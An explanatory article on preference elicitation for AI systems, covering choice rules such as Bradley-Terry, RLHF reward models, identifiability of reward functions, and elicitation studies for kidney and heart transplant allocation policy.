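# Preference elicitation for AI systems: how the design of a choice determines what it reveals

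## What preference elicitation is and how a choice becomes evidence

Preference elicitation is learning what a person values from their answers to questions or from their decisions. An AI system needs this knowledge whenever it acts for someone or advises them, because two people facing the same options, with the same likely consequences, can have good reason to choose differently. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) called it "arguably one of the more important problems facing AI". *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) still describes measuring users' preferences as a fundamental challenge of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.

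Prenatal testing shows how much differences in people's preferences can matter. Two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, amniocentesis and chorionic villus sampling, raise the risk of miscarriage, and the usual advice around 2000 was that every woman over 35 should have one. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) analyses a model of the decision and finds that the best choice depends considerably on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Her age affects the probabilities but is a poor guide to those feelings.

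Another reason developers of language models elicit preferences is that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers need a reward function, which is the utility function that training pushes an AI system to maximise. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Manning's textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences* traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements of its outputs, to domains where a reward function is hard to design by hand.

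### Asking people and observing them

A designer can query people or observe decisions they would have made anyway. A query is one question, usually a request to choose among a few alternatives, called the option set. Observation takes none of the person's time. Websites already record clicks and scrolling, and the *Conclusion* of the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) describes such signals as easier to collect than pairwise comparisons but noisier.

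The larger difference between a query and a record of past choices is that the person designing the query controls the options. Suppose a booking record shows that a traveller paid $32 extra for a flight that arrived an hour earlier. An hour may be worth that much to her, or her employer may have paid, the later flight may have sold out, or she may not have scrolled far enough to see it. A query can rule out these other explanations by stating the options and terms in full. But she doesn't have to pay the $32 in a hypothetical choice, so her answer may not match what she would do at the checkout.

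The two methods reflect a disagreement about what a preference is. On one view, popular among economists, preferences simply represent choices or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The philosophers' view suits elicitation better because it allows for mistaken choices. If every choice were correct by definition, a choice made after misreading the screen would count as a change of taste. If a preference is a judgement, a choice is evidence of it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the choice came about.

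### A short history

In 1938, Paul Samuelson gave economics a method for inferring preferences from observed choices, which became revealed preference theory. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the purchase is evidence that she prefers the first. The method worked for quantities, such as how much bread a household buys at a given price, but it was less useful for choices between distinct options, such as whether a commuter takes the car or the bus.

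Daniel McFadden, who developed a theory for such either-or choices, recalled in Access Magazine in 2002 how his team had forecast demand for BART, the San Francisco rail system, before it opened. Their model of individual travellers' trips predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden added that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, having overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once BART was running. So a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what people value. He also came to think that well-structured hypothetical choices improve forecasts for new products, where past behaviour is least informative.

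Medical decision analysts mostly learned patients' preferences by asking about them. Their standard method requires a long series of questions about each outcome, and patients tire. Chajewska and colleagues shortened the interview by treating a new patient's utility function as uncertain, with a probability distribution estimated from other people's utility functions, and by asking only questions likely to improve the recommendation. Their data came from 51 pregnant women. The model had 108 outcomes, but the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, to bring the expected loss from a wrong recommendation below a threshold. A stricter threshold required 5.9 to 9.0 questions. The program was tested on stored utility functions from the same 51 women, which removed the risk of tired patients or misunderstood questions, so a clinic should probably expect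 to need more questions. Boutilier extended the approach to allow for wrong answers and to plan several questions ahead, with a penalty for each question.

Marketing researchers developed similar methods from mathematical psychology. In conjoint analysis, people judge descriptions of products that differ on several attributes, and the analyst works out what each attribute is worth to them. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, describe a credit-card study with 12 attributes, such as annual price and admission to airport clubs, whose levels could combine in 186,624 ways. The designers cut these to 64 profiles and showed eight to each respondent, who rated how likely they would be to take each card. From such ratings, analysts estimate a number for every level of every attribute, and they can add these numbers to predict demand for a card that no respondent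 saw. *Courtyard by Marriott* describes how Marriott used the same technique to design a hotel chain.

RLHF applies pairwise comparison to the text that language models write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's outputs, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to the fine-tuned version, because it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's errors. The method relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better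 than to write an ideal one.

### Utility, ordinal and cardinal

All these methods estimate utilities, but utilities can carry more or less information. Ordinal information is information about which of two outcomes a person prefers, but not by how much. A utility function u represents someone's preferences in this sense if, for every pair of outcomes A and B,

u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the person likes A at least as much as B.

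Any numbers in the right order can represent a preference ranking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1.

Cardinal information concerns how large one preference is compared with another. One way to get it is to offer a lottery, an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If she values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, then

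u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

On this scale, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The numbers given to the end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. For the same reason, these numbers can't be compared between people. Two travellers can give identical answers even if one of them hardly cares where she goes.

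### Choice rules

To infer a person's utility function from their choices, a designer has to assume how utilities lead to choices. A choice rule is an assumed formula for how likely a person is to pick each option, given their utilities. It uses probabilities because people contradict themselves too often for a designer to make the simpler assumption that they always pick the option with the highest utility.

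Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that every option has a positive weight, and that the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total weight. If the weight of A is exp(u(A)), where exp is the exponential function, the chance of picking A from an option set S is

P(A from S) = exp(u(A)) / (sum of exp(u(B)) over every option B in S).

With only two options, Luce's rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

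P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

In this model, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference in their utilities. It is 50% at a difference of 0, about 73% at 1, and about 95% at 3. Errors are therefore most common when the options are nearly equal, which agrees with Chajewska and colleagues' observation that people's answers are least reliable near indifference. The model also lets us estimate the strength of a preference from repeated choices. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time and C over D 95% of the time, the model implies that the preference for C over D is about three times as strong as the preference for A over B. A different choice rule would give a different ratio from the same data.

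Reward models in RLHF commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward of a response to a given prompt in place of u. Training searches for the reward function that makes the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences in reward are identifiable from these choices, meaning that enough data would determine them. Adding 10 to the reward of every response leaves every predicted choice the same.

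Their running example shows another gap. Someone asked two models who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check the latest sources, and the person preferred that answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this preference is evidence that the second response has the higher reward. But the two responses differ in accuracy, length and caution, and a single comparison cannot show which of these differences led to the preference.

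### What an hour is worth

Suppose a travel assistant has to learn the dollar value, v, that its user places on an hour. At first it knows only that v lies between $0 and $64, with every value in that range equally likely. Suppose also that an hour saved adds v to the utility of a flight and each dollar of price subtracts one. The assistant asks, "Would you pay $32 more to arrive an hour earlier?" A yes means v is above $32 and a no means it is below, so either answer halves the range. The assistant next asks about $48 after a yes or $16 after a no. Six answers without error narrow the range to $1. Each question provides one bit of information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty from asking it. The assistant can learn an amount from yes-or-no answers because each question compares the hour with a price.

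Now the assistant asks whether she prefers her usual flight or one that is both cheaper and an hour faster. She takes the better flight whether her hour is worth $1 or $60, so the assistant learns nothing about v. Asking "Would you pay $80 more?" also fails, because she would say no at every value in the range. Boutilier notes more generally that a query outside the range still considered possible has no value. Conjoint analysis is instead built around choices that require the person to give something up. Green and colleagues describe its central problem as one where option X is better on one attribute and option Y on another.

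Real users sometimes give the wrong answer, and then a yes cannot eliminate half the range. Bayes' rule says how far to move instead:

P(v given the answer) = P(the answer given v) × P(v) / P(the answer).

P(v) is the probability of each value before the question. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability that the assistant assigns to each possible value, and so to each possible utility function, after the answer. The choice rule gives P(the answer given v), and dividing by P(the answer) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

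Boutilier's rule for noisy answers gives each type of question a fixed chance of error. Let that chance be 10%, and let the user say yes to paying $32. Values above $32 held half the probability and predicted a yes with probability 0.9. Values below $32 held the other half and predicted a yes with probability 0.1. Hence

P(v above $32 given yes) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Within each half, all values remain equally likely, and the average estimate of v rises from $32 to $44.80. The lower half keeps 1/10 of the probability, so the assistant can recover if the yes was a mistake. If she then says no to $48, the same calculation puts 3/4 of the probability between $32 and $48, 1/12 above $48 and 1/6 below $32. The lower half's probability rises from 1/10 to 1/6 because a no at $48 is slight evidence that the earlier yes was a mistake.

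When one flight is both cheaper and faster, she picks it with probability 0.9 at every value of v. The 0.9 cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the posterior equals the prior. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the better flight's advantage grows with v, so she is slightly more likely to choose it when v is high, and her choice raises the estimate of v slightly. That increase comes entirely from an assumption about how often people make mistakes on easy questions, which is a poor basis for deciding how to spend someone's money.

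An answer is evidence about v only to the extent that different values of v make different answers likely. The designer therefore needs to work out which features of a decision problem make the answer informative, and about what.

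## Deciding what has to be learned

An answer's usefulness depends on what the designer needs to learn. Suppose the travel assistant has to make a single booking, choosing between two flights that are identical except that one costs $20 more and arrives an hour earlier. As before, v, the value of an hour, could be anywhere between $0 and $64. Asking "Would you pay $20 more?" is enough to choose the flight. Asking about $32 would yield slightly more information about v, 1 bit against 0.9, but if the user said no, the assistant still couldn't choose. If the assistant will be booking flights for years, the $32 question is the better one to ask first.

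A designer has to decide what to learn before writing the question. The smallest target is enough information to make one decision. A designer might also want someone's favourite option, the set of options she finds acceptable, or her full ranking. With four options and no ties, there are four possible favourites and 24 possible rankings. The largest target is a utility function, which also contains cardinal information and can cover combinations that nobody asked her about.

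An elicitation method can ask fewer questions when it has less to learn. Chajewska and colleagues' program could keep its interviews short because it needed only to make a good recommendation. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies decisions that need everyone's approval, such as the release of an AI system. Its algorithm proposes a lottery over the available options, for example sending 90% of traffic to one model and 10% to a safer one, and people accept or reject it. In one example with three people and three options, at least one person rejects each option on its own, but all three accept a lottery with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%. The algorithm works out a person's requirements only when that person rejects the current proposal, so it can finish after learning very little about people who are easy to please.

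The drawback is that answers sufficient for one decision may be useless for the next. If the developers add a fourth model, earlier verdicts on mixtures of the first three don't show how much anyone likes the new one.

### Learning one fact and nothing else

Sometimes a designer wants to learn only the target, to protect people's privacy or comply with data-protection law. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, works out which facts about a ranking can be learned without learning anything more. Kumar assumes that each person has a strict ranking and always picks her highest-ranked option from the set she is shown. Kumar calls a fact "identifiable" only if some collection of option sets reveals it without distinguishing between rankings that agree on it, which is a stricter definition than usual.

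Suppose a person can choose among three products, a, b and c, and an outside option, which is to take nothing. To learn her favourite, the designer offers all four options at once, but her choice doesn't reveal how she ranks the other three. To learn which products are acceptable, meaning better than nothing, the designer offers three pairs: a or nothing, b or nothing, and c or nothing. Her choices reveal which products are acceptable but not how she ranks them.

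Suppose the designer wants to learn a person's best two acceptable products, in no particular order. Ann ranks the products a, b, c and Ben ranks them a, c, b, and both would take any of them over nothing. Ann's shortlist is a and b, while Ben's is a and c, so the designer needs an option set from which they would choose differently. It must contain b and c, the only pair on which they disagree, and exclude a, which both would pick. But any such option set also separates Cara, who ranks the products b, c, a, from Dan, who ranks them c, b, a. Cara and Dan have the same shortlist, b and c, so the designer also learns which of the two each prefers, which isn't needed to identify the shortlist.

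Kumar proves a more general result about shortlist rules that list only acceptable products, never skip a better product for a worse one, return an empty list only when nothing is acceptable, and treat all products alike. The only two identifiable rules of this kind are listing the favourite and listing every acceptable product. A "best k" shortlist is therefore identifiable only if k is one or the total number of products.

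A designer could simply ask for the best two, but the result matters when people need a reason to answer honestly. Kumar relies on a 2021 theorem by Azrieli and colleagues, which shows that a designer can reward people for reporting a fact truthfully, whatever they believe about the odds in the reward scheme, if and only if the fact is identifiable. For the acceptable set, the designer asks a person to list the products she finds acceptable, then draws a product at random and gives it to her if she listed it. An honest list gets her what she prefers whichever product is drawn.

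The same idea fails when the aim is to learn her best two products. She lists two, and a coin flip decides which one she receives, with heads giving the one that comes first in the alphabet. If she ranks the products b, a, c and expects heads, she does better to list b and c than to honestly list a and b, because heads would then give her b rather than a. If she knows that the coin is fair, she does best to answer honestly. This illustrates Kumar's remark that lotteries with stated probabilities allow designers to elicit more facts.

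The model does not allow for mistakes. One careless pick from the four options gives the wrong favourite, and nothing else in the data would expose the error. Further questions would provide a check but could also reveal more than the favourite, so a designer who expects noisy answers may have to give up some privacy to get a reliable result.

### Decisions or outcomes

A designer also has to decide what the preferences should be about. An AI system that allocates scarce resources makes thousands of decisions, and people have views both on individual decisions and on the overall results. Researchers have studied both kinds of views in organ transplantation, where more than 100,000 people are on US waiting lists.

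*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) asked people about individual decisions. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with each other. The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes of patients an allocation policy should consider, and kept the three most common: age, health-related behaviour and general health. They then described eight fictional patients, aged 30 or 70, who drank rarely or heavily and did or did not have skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should receive a single kidney. They chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons involving that patient, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6%.

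From these choices, the researchers estimated Bradley-Terry scores of 1 for the most preferred patient and 0.24 for the runner-up. These scores mean that the first would be chosen over the second in about 81% of comparisons, not that saving the first is four times as important. None of the choices was between saving one patient and saving two, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties between matchings that gave kidneys to the maximum number of people. In simulations, other scores in the same order produced nearly the same matches, so a ranking would have been enough for this purpose.

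The simulations also showed that the new priorities mostly affected patients in pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, and made little difference to everyone else. Respondents could hardly have foreseen this, because they had said who should get one kidney without seeing how their answers would affect the whole exchange.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) uses similar questions in developing US organ allocation policy. Its *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) describes a plan to rank candidates for every organ by points for factors such as medical urgency and placement efficiency. OPTN already uses this system, called continuous distribution, for lungs and is considering it for hearts. To set the weights, it asks people which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more in prioritising a candidate if all else is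 equal. As described, the question omits the size of the difference in each attribute, although distance might matter more than blood type if the difference is 2,000 miles and less if it is 20.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that such questions confuse means with ends. Distance matters to most people only because a donor heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, so a long journey can ruin it. A respondent who is asked how much distance should count has to predict how a scoring rule would affect thousands of transplants. Urgency is hard to weigh for the same reason, since giving hearts to the sickest candidates prevents deaths on the waiting list, but some of those recipients will not live long afterwards. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore ask people which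 results they prefer, and use an optimisation program to find an allocation policy that produces them.

### The heart transplant study

Their study describes each policy by six results:

- the average life years gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among waitlisted patients who receive no transplant
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
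- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the average distance that a heart travels

In one comparison, the second policy had 692 fewer deaths a year than the first, but it also had 95 fewer transplants and gave fewer hearts to patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either policy or say that the two were too close to call.

An algorithm chose each comparison based on earlier answers and needed an average of 39.8 comparisons per person (range 17 to 74). Twenty-six people finished, and another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3 comparisons, so even 40 questions of this kind may be too many for a general audience. The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so their preferences are a poor guide to what patients or the public want.

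On average, life years received a weight of 0.37 and waitlist survival 0.28, and no other result received more than 0.12. But people disagreed substantially about the weights. For example, the transplant rate for hard-to-match patients had a mean weight of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

Zilberstein and colleagues tested the weights by giving each participant ten more comparisons. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding comparisons that were too close to call. The researchers also report 93.6%, but that figure counts a prediction as correct even when the weights favour the policy the participant rejected, as long as the difference in utility is no more than 0.1.

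They then tried to do better with language models. Thirteen participants had explained at least one of their choices in writing. Three models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and Mistral 7B, received these participants' earlier answers and explanations and predicted their answers to the test comparisons. The models were right between 64.6% and 73.1% of the time, against 82.3% for the weights. When the models also received the weights, the best of them reached 79.2%, four answers out of 130 behind the weights alone, which is too small a gap to show much. Still, the explanations evidently contained little that the weights had missed and these models could use, though a stronger model might find more.

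Finally, the researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise the participants' average utility function. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and simulated its decisions from April to December. Their benchmark was the best allocation possible if every future donor and patient were known in advance. The new policy achieved 0.95 of the benchmark's utility, and the current US policy achieved 0.66. Estimated life years gained per heart rose from 4.5 to 10.1, and the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities rose from 58.8% to 66.2%. The average distance hearts travelled also rose, from 610 to 731 miles.

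The ratios 0.95 and 0.66 depend on the arbitrary zero point of the utility scale, so differences in utility are a better comparison. On the reported utilities, the new policy closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and perfect hindsight. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life years closes 77% without using the elicited weights. Most of the improvement therefore comes from pursuing life years, which the current policy does badly. The weights add a smaller gain, mainly by giving more transplants to the two disadvantaged groups.

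The simulation also assumes that hospitals will behave as they have in the past. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026), the same five researchers discuss how people can manipulate clinical features, especially the use of medical devices, to gain a higher priority tier. A new policy would create new opportunities for such manipulation, so the real results could fall short of those that participants chose.

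### The case for asking about individual patients

Zilberstein and colleagues did not ask the same participants to choose between individual patients, so their argument for asking about outcomes rests on reasoning rather than a direct test. Questions about individual patients or their attributes would also reveal things that questions about outcomes would not.

Two policies could produce the same six results even if one counted heavy drinking against a patient and the other ignored it. Many people think this difference matters. In the kidney study, 53 of the 100 people in the first survey mentioned health-related behaviour as something a policy should consider, and 5 mentioned it as something a policy should not. Someone who objects to judging patients by their habits cannot express that objection by comparing waitlist survival rates.

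Outcome questions also depend on a complete list of outcomes, because an optimiser gives no weight to anything the list leaves out. Zilberstein and colleagues drew up their list with clinical experts, while Freedman and colleagues let members of the public propose the attributes. Freedman and colleagues add that general principles tend to be vague and to conflict in practice, but people can often judge a concrete case without first settling on a theory.

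A designer could combine the two approaches by first asking about individual cases to find out which features of a patient a policy may use, and then asking about outcomes to choose among the policies that use only those features. Outcome questions seem clearly better for setting the weights, because respondents don't have to predict the outcomes themselves, which a computer can do more accurately.

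### Why the designer has to assume some structure

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted a utility function, not just a judgment of today's policies, because the policy options will change with medical practice and the supply of donors. But a few dozen answers cannot determine a utility function that could have any shape.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that monotonicity, the assumption that more of a good thing never lowers an outcome's utility, is too weak on its own. They consider outcomes that have the same positive score on half of the objectives and zero on the other half. None of these outcomes is at least as good as another on every objective, so monotonicity doesn't determine how they compare, and a person could accept any collection of them and reject the rest. There are 20 such outcomes with six objectives, 252 with ten and 184,756 with twenty.

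When two people each have their own list of acceptable outcomes, finding one that both accept is a known problem in computer science. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange to find out whether their lists overlap grows in proportion to the number of possible entries, even if the procedure may fail a third of the time. Finding the best outcome for two people with arbitrary monotone utilities therefore takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A comparison with three possible answers supplies at most about 1.6 bits, so the number of questions grows exponentially too.

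The proof shows that a designer can't keep adding objectives without assuming something about how they combine. But with six objectives it involves only 20 outcomes, so it doesn't rule out a richer model for heart transplants.

The usual assumption is that utility is linear:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆.

Each x is one of the six results, scaled so that higher is better, and each w is that result's weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Under this assumption, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives.

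The drawback of a linear utility is that it cannot represent preferences that depend on how good things already are. In the study, life years per heart ranged from 5 to 22 and waitlist survival from 50% to 100%. With the average weights, one more life year per heart is worth 0.37/17, or about 0.022, and one percentage point of survival is worth 0.28/50, or 0.0056. An extra life year therefore justifies a loss of 3.9 points of survival, whether survival starts at 95% or at 60%. Many people would accept that loss more readily at 95% than at 60%. A linear utility also cannot represent someone who rejects every policy that gives hearts to fewer than half of hard-to-match patients, or someone who puts preventing waitlist deaths before everything else.

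Conjoint analysis allows for diminishing returns because it assigns each level of an attribute its own number. With five levels for each of six objectives, and the lowest level of each set to zero, the designer would have to learn 24 numbers instead of six. Even then, the value of a gain in one objective could not depend on the level of another.

The weights in the heart study mispredicted about one in five of the answers that expressed a clear preference. Some of those answers were probably careless, and others may reflect thresholds or priorities that no set of weights can represent. Asking some of the comparisons twice would help tell the two apart, because someone with a firm threshold should give the same answer again.

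## Choosing the form of the answer: comparisons, rankings, ratings, gambles and prices

The travel assistant could ask its user to pick one of two flights, put five in order, score each out of ten, say whether one is "much better", choose between a flight and a gamble, or name a price. These forms differ in how much work they take, how consistently people answer them, and what they could reveal even with unlimited answers. A designer should first check what a form can reveal, because more data can't remove that limit.

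### What unlimited answers would reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function f. For any reward function R, f(R) is the data that a person with that reward function would produce if they could go on answering forever. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group:

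R₁ and R₂ are in the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂).

A learning algorithm can find the right group of reward functions, but the data don't show which one is the person's own.

This ambiguity is harmless if the application would treat every member of the group alike. Let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best decision. The data are sufficient if, for every R₁ and R₂,

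f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam could have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for the three cities, or 10, 1 and 0, and would make the same comparisons either way. An assistant that books her favourite available destination needs only the order. But if it has to choose between Bangkok for certain and a standby ticket with equal chances of Cardiff and Amsterdam, it also needs to know how much she likes Bangkok relative to the other two. The standby ticket has an average utility of 5, so the assistant should book Bangkok if Bangkok's utility is 9 and take the standby ticket if it is 1. It can't work out Bangkok's utility from comparisons of the three cities.

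Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for agents that act over many steps. A trajectory, ξ, is a sequence of steps, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ:

G(ξ) = R(step 0) + γR(step 1) + γ²R(step 2) + …

The return is the utility of the whole trajectory. A person might compare trajectories in any of these ways:

- Noiseless comparisons: she always picks the higher return, so she ranks ξ₂ at least as high as ξ₁ exactly when G(ξ₂) ≥ G(ξ₁).
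- Boltzmann-noisy comparisons: P(ξ₂ over ξ₁) = exp(βG(ξ₂)) / (exp(βG(ξ₁)) + exp(βG(ξ₂))). This is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra number, β, which is higher for people who make fewer mistakes.
- Comparisons of lotteries: she picks the lottery over trajectories that has the higher average return.

For comparisons of complete trajectories, the results are as follows.

| Unlimited data | What remains unknown about the returns |
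|---|---|
| Noiseless comparisons | Everything that their order does not settle |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons, with β known | A constant: G and G + b fit equally well |
| Comparisons of lotteries | A constant and the unit: G and aG + b fit equally well, for any a > 0 |

Comparisons of complete trajectories determine the rewards of individual steps less fully than they determine returns. Suppose each state s is assigned an arbitrary number Φ(s), and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a complete trajectory these additions cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting state. If Φ has the same value k at every starting state, every return falls by k, and no comparison of complete trajectories can detect the change. Comparisons of short fragments can detect it. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every step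 that is possible in the environment. Noiseless comparisons of the same fragments never determine the unit of reward, and in some environments they reveal only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero.

The unknown a and b don't affect which action is best, because aG + b ranks every lottery in the same order as G. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are good enough for choosing the best action. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they reveal only an order, which isn't enough when actions have uncertain results.

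### Why mistakes carry information

It may seem odd that someone who makes mistakes reveals more than someone who doesn't. But a person who never errs picks A over B every time, whether A is slightly better or vastly better. Under Boltzmann noise, the share of times she picks A, p, gives the size of the difference:

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

The formula works only if it assumes the right kind of noise. Under Boutilier's rule, with a fixed 10% chance of error, she picks A 90% of the time however strongly she prefers it, so even unlimited answers reveal only the order of her preferences. If her errors instead follow a normal distribution, the earlier example's choice rates of 95% and 73% imply that one preference is about 2.7 times as strong as the other, rather than three times. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that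 people's choices are unlikely to match it.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, add that choice rates may not measure importance. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, just as nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice. Because the rates are the same, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements equal value. Choice rates are also rarely available, since most datasets for training language models contain only one comparison of each pair of responses. A designer who needs to know how strong a preference is would do better to ask about it than to infer it from mistaken choices.

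### The standard gamble

One method is the standard gamble, the kind of lottery question that gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Her ranking shows only that B's utility is between 0 and 1. If she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, B's utility is 0.7.

Few people can name their point of indifference, but a designer can find it by offering ordinary choices and raising or lowering the chance of A after each answer, as the travel assistant did with its prices. Seven answers without error narrow B's utility to a range of less than 0.01. Each answer is only a comparison, so the cardinal information comes from the probabilities the designer put into the options. Real decisions under uncertainty can supply similar information.

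The justification for the calculation comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s when a person's choices between lotteries amount to maximising average utility. Whitfill and Slocum list the conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
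- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X after the designer mixes both with the same chance of Z.

Someone who meets these conditions has a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Real people often don't meet them. Someone who refuses any risk of C, however small, has no point of indifference, so the standard gamble can't be used to assign B a number. Someone who strongly prefers certainty demands a higher chance of A before giving up B, which makes B look better than it would if neither option were certain. The 0.7 is therefore a good guide to her choices between similar gambles, but a weaker guide to how much she would enjoy B.

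### How comparisons can pick the wrong model

Whitfill and Slocum prove that the comparisons used in RLHF cannot always identify the best language model. Suppose a developer must choose between two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives a better answer to a question about drug doses, and Model 2 writes a better birthday poem. The developer should release the model that does better on the prompt they care more about.

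Both developers give the same answers when they compare two responses to the same prompt, preferring Model 1's advice on doses and Model 2's poem. Any training algorithm that receives only these answers therefore selects the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind don't help. In the terms used by Skalse and colleagues, the data put the two developers in the same group, but the application requires separating them.

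The proof is narrower than the paper's claim that alignment needs cardinal feedback. It assumes noiseless answers and covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The designer could tell the two developers apart by asking which of the two improvements matters more. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses this format, although its labels came from GPT-4.1 rather than people. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result that explains why the format works. Under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of the differences in utility between pairs of options determines the utility function, apart from its zero point and unit. The designer can therefore get cardinal information from purely ordinal answers, as long as the questions compare differences in utility.

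### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum asked a more direct question. They showed labellers two responses to a prompt and asked for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 amounts. Whitfill and Slocum reported that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing a response.

The training procedure looks for a reward function r whose differences match the amounts. If a labeller would pay w to replace response y with response y′, training minimises the sum of

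(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

over all the examples. An improvement worth $5 should therefore produce five times the difference in reward of an improvement worth $1.

To check that the amounts were more than noise, the researchers compared this procedure with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. On held-out examples, the model trained on amounts predicted the labellers' amounts with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than the DPO model's. The amounts therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn and that the comparisons alone don't supply. But a model trained on amounts should be better at predicting them, so this result doesn't show that the amounts measure what people care about.

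A small experiment tested that more directly. Labellers judged responses to three prompts, giving a choice and an amount for each, then said which of two models they preferred overall if the models differed only on those prompts. In 401 trials, the method that used the amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, it was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either model counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. Some labellers may have based their overall choice on the amounts they had just given, which would make the method look more accurate than it is.

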